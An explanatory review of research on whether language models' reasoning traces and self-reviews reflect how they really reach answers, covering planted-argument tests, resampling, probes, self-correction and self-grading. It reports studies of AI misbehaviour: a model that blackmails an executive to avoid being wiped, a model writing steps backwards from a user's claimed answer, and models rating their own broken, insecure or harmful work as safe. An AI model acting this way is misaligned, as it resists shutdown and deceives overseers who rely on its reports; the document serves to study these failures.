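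There is little evidence on newer models. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, compared answers with and without a trace on 100 school maths problems. With one trace per problem, the answers differed 54% of the time for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are hard to trust. Mehta counts any difference as evidence of faithfulness, even one caused by the software misreading an answer. Claude's score also rose to 89% when Mehta drew five traces per problem. The test scores each trace separately, so drawing more should not change the average much.

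### Planting a whole argument

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) replaces the single mistake with a complete false argument. For each of 7,186 problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible but flawed reasoning towards a particular wrong answer. The problems cover seven tasks, including maths, code, legal questions and reviews of scientific papers. Han and colleagues placed the false argument just after the marker that opens the trace, so the model under test carried on as though it had written the argument itself. They also ran each problem without the false argument.

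Their definition of faithfulness relies on the "stance" of a piece of text, meaning the answer it supports. An LLM judge extracted the stance of the reasoning, of any explanation shown to the user and of the final answer. If o is the normal output and o′ is the output after the planted argument, the score is

RF(o, o′) = χ(o) × χ(o′) × κ(o, o′)

where each term is 1 or 0. The term χ is 1 if the stance stays the same from each part to the next, or if the later part identifies what was wrong with the earlier one. For o′, the planted argument counts as the first part. The term κ is 1 if the planted argument made a difference, so that either the new reasoning or the new answer has a different stance from its counterpart in the normal run. Han and colleagues scored only cases where the planted argument opposed the model's original conclusion, which was 73% of them on average.

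Across 12 open-weight reasoning models, 49.7% of the scored cases failed. Qwen3-32B was the most faithful, at 73.3%, and Magistral-Small the least, at 26.1%. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The larger of two Qwen3 models scored far higher than the smaller one, but the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models scored slightly lower. Most failures were inconsistencies in the run with the planted argument, where the model continued from an argument for one answer, then reasoned towards or gave another without mentioning any error. Inconsistency was comparatively rare in normal runs.

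RFEval shows that when a trace goes wrong, a model often corrects itself silently, so the reader sees an argument for one answer followed by a different answer. It doesn't show that half of all ordinary traces are rationalizations. The planted text is off-policy, meaning that the model didn't write it, and a model that abruptly drops the argument may be rejecting someone else's words. The formula also sets κ to 0 and counts the case as unfaithful even when the model spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer.

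Reinforcement learning seems to make this worse. Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. MiMo-7B scored 60.1% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, and 46.3% after subsequent reinforcement learning. Olmo-3-7B also fell, from 61.4% to 50.9%. This is probably because supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to produce a coherent trace and answer together, whereas the usual reinforcement learning reward depends on the format and the final answer. The evidence is limited, since it comes from two families of small models.

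Accuracy did not predict faithfulness. After Han and colleagues controlled for differences between models and between tasks, the correlation was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31), so a modest positive relationship is still possible. The design also makes one harder to detect, because the planted argument always supports a wrong answer, and a model that follows it coherently can be faithful and wrong. Even so, an auditor cannot infer from a high benchmark score that a model's reasoning is faithful.

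### Resampling from a chosen sentence

All these edits share a weakness, which is that the model continues from text it might never have written. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, get round this by having the model write the replacement. To measure the effect of one sentence, they keep everything before it and run the model 100 times from that point, so that each run produces a new sentence and a new continuation. They keep the runs whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original. They also run the model 100 times with the original sentence in place, and compare the answers:

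importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here Sᵢ is the original sentence and Tᵢ its replacement, ≉ means "differs in meaning from", and A and A′ are the final answers with the original and the replacement. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the final answer is 19 in 80% of runs with the original sentence and 20 in the other 20%, while with a replacement the shares are 30% and 70%. The importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

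One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model starts towards 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the right answer is 19. Between sentences 6 and 12, the expected accuracy of the continuations steadily falls. In sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and accuracy rises sharply. Early answering misses this improvement because a model that has to answer straight after sentence 13 has a good plan but hasn't yet done the conversion, so it still gets the answer wrong.

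Bogdan and colleagues analysed 20 traces from ten hard maths problems. Early answering gave the most weight to calculations. Resampling gave more weight to sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt, because many of the calculations follow from a plan the model has already made. An auditor looking for the decisive error may therefore do better to start with the choice of approach than with the arithmetic. Resampling takes a lot of computation, though. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so 100 runs from each sentence would mean 14,400 continuations per trace.

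*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured how far hand edits can mislead. In the main scenario, a model acting as an email assistant learns that the company plans to wipe it and finds material it could use to blackmail the executive responsible. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or mentions of alternatives. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on the outcome. Resampled sentences, which had similar meanings but were generated by the model at that point in the trace, had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail altogether. Handwritten sentences also left the next few lines unchanged 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones. A null result from a hand edit may therefore mean only that the model ignored a sentence that didn't fit.

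A model can also restate an idea after an experimenter removes it, so Macar and colleagues keep resampling until the idea no longer appears in the rest of the trace, and only then measure the effect. In the blackmail traces, statements about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four rounds. Removing them barely changed the decision, though a reader would probably have taken them as the motive. Removing planning sentences had a larger effect. The method works only on text, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't rule out a motive inside the model that doesn't depend on the removed sentences.

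### Looking for the answer before the trace begins

With an open-weight model, a researcher can also examine activations, the lists of numbers that the layers compute at each token. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about the model from its activations. To look for post-hoc reasoning, she records the activations at the last token before the trace, trains a probe to predict the eventual answer from them, and tests it on new questions. If the probe succeeds, the activations contained information about the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

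Cox and colleagues found such information in all five of their chat models. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the anachronism questions and on judgements of social behaviour. On logical deduction, where the trace generally helped most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did the same with two small reasoning models that had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator. Their probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 before the first token of the trace. This early prediction matched one made at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time.

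A successful prediction doesn't prove that the model has decided. Whether any available tool suits the request is a fact about the prompt, and a probe that detects it will predict the decision even if the model makes up its mind much later. Both teams therefore tried to change the decision by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations. For the tool decision, with h an activation and α the strength of the push,

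v = average of h before tool calls − average of h before other responses

h′ = h + αv

At the highest steering strengths, pushing towards a tool call changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on one benchmark and 79% of GLM-Z1-9B's on another. Pushing GLM-Z1-9B away from a call changed only around 10% of its decisions on one of the benchmarks. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

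When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool could set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music. When steered, it wrote that the tool only adjusts volume, speculated about what the user might want, and set the volume to 100. In experiments by Cox and colleagues, one steered model supported a wrong answer about sport by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true premises but drew conclusions that didn't follow.

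These examples show that a model can write reasons for a conclusion that something else imposed. They are weaker evidence about unsteered traces, because both teams kept adding the vector while the model wrote, so it affected every line of the reasoning as well as the state before it began. Cox and colleagues also steered a reasoning model, and few of its answers changed. They take this as corroboration, but it could equally mean that a model trained to reason at length is less committed to an answer at the start.

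Without steering the model, researchers at Anthropic found it working backwards from a user's answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs, which map how internal features contribute to one another and to the next token on a single prompt. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not compute, along with an answer the user claimed to have found. The model wrote down a value for the cosine, multiplied it and arrived at the user's answer. The graph traced the cosine value back to that answer, so the model had chosen the value that would produce it. To a reader, the written steps look like an ordinary calculation. An attribution graph describes a simplified substitute for the network on one prompt, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

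*Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that can choose to abstain from acting. It placed probes at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the trace and found that the decision emerged late rather than gradually. It also warns against relying on probes at the end of the trace, because the activations may by then contain information copied from the written explanation. Agreement between the activations and the explanation therefore doesn't show that the stated reason existed before it was written.

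### Traces that continue after the answer is settled

If a model settles on an answer early, the rest of its trace may add nothing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the large reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in each trace, they tried to predict the final answer with a probe, by making the model answer at once, and by asking another language model whether the text so far committed to an answer. They call a trace "performative" when the first two methods find the answer well before the third.

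On a cleaned-up version of MMLU, where many questions need only recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, and the reader of the text caught up later. On the hardest GPQA questions, all three started low and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarised this as the average difference between the slopes of the probe's and the reader's accuracy curves. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA, which suggests that on hard questions the answer emerged as the model wrote. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so much of the difference remained on hard questions.

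One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence from the start, and its confidence stayed high. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

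The evidence doesn't establish that the extra reasoning is just for show, as the word "performative" suggests. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer may still have good reason to check it. But the extra text made little difference on MMLU. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance.

It matters to auditors whether phrases like "wait" mark a real change of mind. Boppana and colleagues counted backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in R1's MMLU traces. These made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. They write in their abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but these figures show only about a twofold difference. The phrases also didn't reliably come just before or just after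 a shift in the probe's prediction, and the pattern varied by model and dataset. A trace with many such phrases is more likely to reflect real uncertainty, but a particular "wait" doesn't show where in the trace the model was uncertain.

### How difficulty changes the role of the trace

How difficult a problem is for the particular model explains much of the variation between these results. Lanham and colleagues tested this with addition problems that varied in the number of terms and digits. Models gave the same answer with and without a trace more often when the problem was easier or the model was larger. On seven of their eight standard tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of a 175-billion-parameter model. Boppana and colleagues found a similar trend in the R1 family, where the probe could generally find the answer earlier in larger models.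 A model can therefore need the written steps to reach an answer that a more capable model reaches without them and then justifies.

RFEval tests something different, whether a model stays coherent after reading a false argument. Its scores seem to point the other way, with the lowest on code (24.2%) and maths (28.1%) and the highest on legal questions (70.2%). On a maths problem, the model can work out the right answer despite the false argument, and it often does so without writing down the correction. A legal question may have several defensible answers, so the model can follow the false argument without contradicting itself.

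### Reasoning that an influence has tilted

Another possibility, besides computation and rationalization, is that a model works towards an answer it hasn't yet settled on, while something it never mentions affects its choices along the way. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They took 40 questions on which a professor's hint made a distilled version of R1 more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they picked one trace in which the model gave that answer without citing the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the first part of the trace and let the model finish it 100 times. They repeated this with longer and longer parts of the trace.

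The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the transplanted part grew longer. If the model had just added a justification to an answer it had already settled on, the hint's effect might have come from one obviously bad step, which a model without the hint would reject. The hint also affected how the model checked itself, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with the hint. The researchers chose these cases because the hint had worked, so the cases don't show how common the pattern is. But they suggest that an auditor who looks for a single false sentence may not find one.

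The same team studied eight prompts that asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview an applicant for an IT job, all of which produced variable answers. Only the name and email address on the CV changed, to suggest a Black woman, a White man or another combination. The researchers grouped similar sentences from thousands of traces and used resampling to estimate how each kind of sentence affected the decision. Sentences describing the applicant as overqualified, for example, pushed the decision strongly towards rejection. Some kinds of sentence appeared at different rates in the Black female and White male versions, and the difference in rate correlated weakly (0.25) with the sentence's effect on the decision.

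In a separate regression, the presence or absence of such sentences accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on average, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs. The regression can't rule out that the name influenced the sentences and the decision separately. If the name did affect the decision through the sentences, then when a trace gives overqualification as the reason for rejecting an applicant, it may really have counted against her. An auditor would still have to read many traces for the same CV under another name to learn that this reason comes up less often with that name.

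## How well a model reviews its own reasoning

Comparing many traces for the same CV takes time, so a developer who doubts an answer will usually ask the model to check its own work first. Coding assistants already do this when they review a patch they have just written. In self-review, the model has to notice an error (monitoring) and then correct it (control).

### Generate, critique, revise

The usual method is a loop of three prompts. The model answers a question, reviews its answer and describes any problems, then answers the question again with that feedback in the prompt. Early papers reported large gains from such loops. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of these gains to the use of an answer key. The earlier experimenters had stopped the loop as soon as the model's answer matched the key, so the model could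 not change a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model and task | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | Revised once, no key | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

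Even the gains made with the answer key are weak evidence of how well a model reviews its own reasoning. The commonsense questions have five options each, so a program that replaced every wrong answer from GPT-3.5 with a random untried option, and did this twice, would reach about 87.9% accuracy without reviewing any reasoning.

Without the key, accuracy fell on both tasks, and it also fell for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review prompt on those two models, and every one left accuracy below its starting point. The arithmetic of revision helps to explain this. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and s the share of right answers that it spoils, then

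change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × s

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and, on review, fixes 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 4% of its right ones. It gains 3 points and loses 3.6, so its accuracy falls slightly even though it fixes errors at a much higher rate than it creates them. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed its answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

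Reviewing also costs money, since one round takes three calls to the model and two rounds take five. A developer could instead spend that money on asking the question several times and taking the most common answer. Huang and colleagues compared this majority vote with a debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% on the school maths problems and the vote scored 88.2%. They also found a case where the review prompt had contained instructions that were missing from the first prompt. When they moved those instructions to the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any review, and reviewing lowered this to 75.1%.

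A model can detect an error in its reasoning and still fail to correct it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured detection and correction separately in three models. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of errors but corrected only 26.8%. A Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, presumably because a second attempt can succeed even if the model hasn't identified what went wrong in the first. When the models were given their own guesses about where the error was, they corrected fewer errors, with GPT-3.5 falling to 15.5% and Claude to 12.8%. Repeated rounds of reflection raised Claude's correction rate to 60.8%, but that rate covers only answers that were initially wrong, so it doesn't measure how many right answers became wrong in the extra rounds.

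The most accurate of the three models, a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%. The mistakes that a strong model still makes may be harder to fix. The rate is also uncertain because the model made few errors.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model that fails to correct an error may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of labelled turns, and an experimenter can write text into any of them. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, and the model objects and gives 2. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter starts the model's reply with the statement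 that the answer is 3. The model then ends its turn without correcting the error.

The measure compares accuracy in the two versions, where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Suppose a model recovers from 80% of errors when they appear in the user's turn and 28% of the same errors when they appear in its own. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. A weaker model that recovers from 20% and 7% has the same blind spot, because the figure measures the relative gap between the two conditions, not how well the model corrects errors overall. If a model recovers from more errors in its own turn than in the user's, say 66% against 60%, the blind spot is negative.

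Tsui used 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder solutions with real mistakes made by language models. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 also had it, at 52.5% and 41.4%. On tasks outside maths, such as logical deduction, it averaged 62.8%.

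Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would lower it from 64.5% to about 7%. Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% accuracy with its reasoning mode off. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it scored with reasoning on. These models could evidently correct most of the planted errors they had let stand, but they didn't start doing so without a prompt.

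Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In the usual datasets for teaching a model to follow instructions, the median example contains no correction markers, such as "wait", "but" or "hmm". In two datasets built from the output of reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so models trained on those answers get few examples of mistakes being corrected. To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Over 98% of those traces had nothing to do with maths, while the test problems were mostly mathematical, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of self-correction. Reasoning models, which learn from far more text of this kind, had blind spots near or below zero.

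Tsui also looked for the effect in the activations of two small models. With h as the activation at the last token of the error,

d = average of (h with the error in the model's turn − h with the error in the user's turn)

Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of d while the model processed an error in its own turn made its internal state more like its state when processing a user's error. The model made corrections more often as the multiple increased from one to three, while a random vector of the same length generally had little effect. A direction computed on one dataset also worked on the other two. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along d, so the word seems to trigger corrections in some other way.

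It is less clear what the direction represents. As Tsui acknowledges, moving the error from the user's turn to the model's always changes its position in the conversation too. When a user's message ends with a false statement, the model is expected to reply, whereas it would normally stop after stating its own answer. The blind spot could therefore arise because nothing prompts the model to check its answer, rather than because it is more lenient towards its own words. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tried to separate some of these explanations. Presenting a model's own claim as someone else's helped more than telling the model to distrust itself or repeating the claim within the trace. But the paper used only 30 cases per setting, and the experimenters had already located the faulty claim, which is often the hardest part of a review.

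Most of the planted errors behind the 64.5% figure were easy for the models to recognise, whereas a model often doesn't know how to avoid its natural errors. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in use. To test natural errors, Tsui collected ones that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them again in the user's turn. Moving them there led the models to catch only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models had the knowledge to catch at least that share, but the test doesn't show why they missed the rest.

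### What reflection changes in a reasoning model

Reasoning models already write "wait" without prompting, so the practical question is whether they then fix anything. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. Another language model extracted every line that proposed an answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of these extractions. Kang and colleagues treated everything after the first such answer as reflection and checked whether each later answer differed from the one before.

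Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning they kept a right answer right or left a wrong answer unchanged. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most first answers were right and reflection could at best confirm them. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model goes on to fix. Kang and colleagues provide a way to estimate this, because they also tried stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found an answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Stopping early therefore left 19.1% of answers wrong, and continuing fixed 3.8 of those 19.1 points, or about a fifth, after subtracting any right answers that it spoiled. The true share may be lower,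 since the detector sometimes makes mistakes and could have stopped the model before it had really answered.

So reflection within the trace does slightly more good than harm, an improvement on the loops of 2023, but most wrong answers stay uncorrected. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit in the checking that DeepSeek-R1 does after giving an answer. Only five failed answers became correct, all through formatting changes. In many traces, the model restarted the problem without identifying why its previous attempt had failed.

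The models that Kang and colleagues studied also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so repeated checking isn't a reliable sign that a question was difficult for the model. Boppana and colleagues found more backtracking in uncertain traces, but they counted changes of direction, and a model can restate the same answer many times without changing direction.

Training on reflections improves a model's accuracy mainly by making its first answers better. Kang and colleagues cut reasoning traces after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and fine-tuned two small models on each version, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Training on the longest version gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3.

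They then varied the share of training problems whose trace included a successful correction, from none to all. The chance that a right answer would follow a wrong one stayed between about 4% and 6%. Tsui's fine-tuning, however, had greatly improved the same Llama model's response to planted errors. The two results are compatible because even the traces without a correction were full of re-checking, so a model could learn the habit equally well from them, but re-checking a hard problem does not guarantee finding the mistake.

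### Planning, monitoring and evaluating on instruction

If unprompted reflection is mostly repetition, a more demanding prompt might improve it. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) uses prompts based on the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking. In the planning phase, the model restates the task and outlines a method. In the monitoring phase, it tracks its intermediate results and looks for errors. In the evaluation phase, it checks the finished answer against the task and the plan.

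They compared these prompts with three others. One asked for a direct answer, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and an earlier "metacognitive" prompt asked the model to assess a first attempt and state its confidence. They tested Llama-3-8B, which has no reasoning training, and Qwen3-8B, which writes a reasoning trace by default. Both models have about eight billion parameters. They used the CorrectBench dataset to test error correction.

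| Model and task | Direct | Step by step | Earlier metacognitive prompt | Plan, monitor, evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, school maths | 80.71% | 77.98% | 74.26% | 69.55% |
| Llama-3-8B, predicting a program's output | 5.25% | 25.62% | 3.38% | 5.12% |
| Llama-3-8B, CorrectBench | 52.91% | 75.02% | 74.86% | 68.14% |
| Qwen3-8B, school maths | 91.72% | 90.89% | 88.38% | 91.65% |
| Qwen3-8B, CorrectBench | 79.03% | 82.15% | 82.56% | 82.56% |
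| Qwen3-8B, competition maths | 4.82% | 4.93% | 5.57% | 5.89% |

The new prompt's structure lowered Llama's score on school maths by 11 points. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that keeping to the format interfered with solving the problems. On CorrectBench, Llama did better with the new prompt than with the direct prompt, but worse than with plain step-by-step reasoning. They present this score as a success because it beats the direct prompt. For Qwen, the new prompt came first or second on all six benchmarks, usually by a small margin.

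The competition results probably reflect the limit on response length more than metacognition. Elenjical and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens. Kang and colleagues allowed the same Qwen model longer responses, and on the 2024 edition of the competition it averaged 18,962 tokens per problem and scored 82.1%. The problem sets differ, but a score of 5.89% under the 2,048-token limit suggests that most attempts were cut off before reaching an answer.

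The abstract's main claim is a threefold increase in successful self-correction. This figure comes from human volunteers who read Qwen's traces for 580 pairs of responses and recorded what happened after each error. With the new prompt, the model made 24 errors, correctly diagnosed 14 and improved its answer in 12 cases. With the other prompts combined, it made 43 errors and attempted to fix 20, but correctly diagnosed only 12 and improved its answer in 7 cases. The difference between 12 of 24 and 7 of 43 is unlikely to be chance. For a practical user, though, the strongest alternative is step-by-step reasoning, where the model improved its answer after 3 of 12 errors. That comparison is inconclusive because there were so few errors.

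The volunteers also found the new traces more trustworthy in 84.1% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The interface hid which prompt produced each trace, but a trace divided into planning and evaluation is easy to recognise. This preference shows only that the traces were plausible.

Every phase also adds text, which costs money. To limit this, Elenjical and colleagues had the model label each question "fast" or "slow" in at most 60 tokens, and used the structured prompt only for the slow ones. Qwen's score on predicting program output rose by two points, but Llama's score on CorrectBench dropped from 68.14% to 57.34%. The researchers suspect that the model mistook short questions for easy ones, and so skipped the structured prompt when it needed it.

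### Marking its own work

A review doesn't have to correct anything to be useful. A model might only give its work a score, and a person or another program could then look at the low-scoring cases. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models mark their own work fairly. They count ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, although they name eleven, and they compared three arrangements:

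- **Same turn.** The model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.
- **Previous turn.** The model produces the work, and the user's next message asks for a rating.
- **Fresh context.** A new conversation begins, with the work in the user's turn.

In one test, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Each project's own test suite was used to check whether the patch worked. When the models gave their ratings in a fresh context, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the rating was requested in the next message after the patch, and to 0.89 when the patch and rating were in the same turn. These figures come from a single code-correctness setting and are not averages over all the models.

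AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it wouldn't change if a model added one point to its rating of everything it wrote. The AUROC fell because models inflated their ratings of broken patches, where accuracy was most needed, more than their ratings of working ones.

Risk ratings also shifted. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when they reviewed it straight after writing it. In simulated office tasks, a model sometimes rated a harmful action 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 after taking the action itself. Equally large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

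Telling a model who wrote the work had little effect on its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues stated in a fresh context that the code was the model's own, or another model's, a given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the model's own work was already in its side of the conversation, and it was usually much weaker when they put another model's work there instead. The models therefore seem to recognise their own work, or remain committed to it, in some way that a label naming the author doesn't reproduce.

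A developer could easily miss the effect of format, because the convenient way to test a reviewer is to collect a fixed set of examples and place them in the conversation as if the model had written them. When Khullar and colleagues did this with another model's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats, so a test with only these off-policy examples would have shown no difference.

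This seems to conflict with Tsui's results, since Tsui also planted text that the model hadn't written and found a large effect. However, Tsui's models weren't asked to check anything and could simply continue, whereas Khullar and colleagues always asked for a rating. An explicit request may have much the same effect as "Wait". Self-attribution bias is the bias that remains after the request, and it depends more on the model having actually produced the work.

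Khullar and colleagues varied how many reasoning tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use when rating harmful code, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. So the training that makes reasoning models good at recovering from planted errors doesn't seem to make them impartial graders. The experiments used short interactions, and the bias could be larger or smaller in an agent that has been working for hours.

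### Choosing an arrangement

The evidence suggests that a model reviews its own reasoning better in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the work into a new conversation, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) builds a method around the same idea, though it doesn't measure the blind spot directly. A fresh context costs more than a follow-up question because the provider can't reuse its earlier computation on the conversation. When a developer can't afford that, explicitly prompting the model to look again is better than relying on it to do so unasked.

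It is safer to use the review to flag an answer than to let it overwrite the answer, because under the formula for revision, a reviewer that is right about most errors can still lower the accuracy of a good model. A flagged answer can go to a source of information that the model didn't have, such as a test suite, a calculator or a person. The answer key in the early experiments was an unrealistic source, but running a program's tests is realistic. Another option is a verifier trained to check individual steps.

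Anyone who adopts self-review should also test it on work the model has just produced, and compare it with a majority vote that costs the same. On the school maths problems, voting gave better results for the money. But voting can make bias worse, because it removes random errors and a bias isn't random. If a model rejects an applicant in 70% of runs because of her career break, a majority vote over nine independent runs will reject her about 90% of the time.

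A fresh context has a similar weakness, because it removes the model's commitment to what it has written but not the beliefs it acquired in training. In the warehouse example, a new copy of the same model might well agree that nine months of childcare suggests weaker commitment. The errors in these experiments were mostly in maths and code, where rereading can expose a contradiction. But a biased inference needn't contradict anything else in the trace. If the applicant's surname affected the decision and the trace doesn't mention it, the fresh reviewer has even less evidence of the bias. The original model could do better only if it had some access to influences it never wrote down.

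## Whether a model can report influences its trace leaves out

When a trace doesn't mention the factor that decided an answer, an auditor can still ask the model for its reasons. The model will nearly always give some, but they may be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. Internally, the model ran several calculations in parallel, one of which placed the sum near 92, but when asked about its method, it described steps it hadn't used. On another problem, involving a square root and rounding down, its description matched the calculations it had run. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong et al., 2025) cites both cases as signs that models can sometimes report their own calculations, but not reliably.

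### What a self-report has to add

A model's explanation of itself is useful to an auditor only if it draws on something she can't see. Suppose a model says it probably rejected an applicant because of her career break. If a different model, shown the same application and decision, would have guessed the same reason, the self-report adds nothing to an outside reading. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) therefore require privileged access for introspection, meaning that the report must draw on something the input alone doesn't reveal.

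They add a stricter condition, which they call second-order computation. A first-order representation is about the task, for example that an applicant is overqualified. A second-order representation is about another representation, for example that the model reached this judgement by guessing. They compare this to a reflective program, which uses the values in its memory as an ordinary program does, but can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

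Accurate reports can't establish this second condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grows beyond a certain size. The rule might detect tampering very reliably without representing anything about the model's processing. An auditor could accept such a rule because she needs reports that are accurate and tell her something new, however the model produces them, so privileged access matters more to her than second-order computation.

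People often fail the same test. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the right-most pair nearly four times as often as the left-most. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives a reason that played no part. In other experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, outsiders who had only read about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants, so the participants seem to have relied on common ideas about why people do things.

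### Predicting labels from the model's own activations

Ji-An and colleagues adapted a technique called neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to influence it. They gave language models short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour, and averaged the activations for each sentence into a single list of numbers, h. They then chose a direction w in the space of activations and computed a score:

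s = w · h

Each sentence got a label of 0 or 1, depending on whether its score was low or high. The model saw a series of labeled sentences and had to predict the label of a new one, without being told what the labels meant.

One of the directions best separated moral sentences from immoral ones. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and most of these had no clear meaning. Llama-3.1-8B predicted the labels more accurately as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction. Among the principal components, it did better on the earlier ones, which account for more of the variation. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

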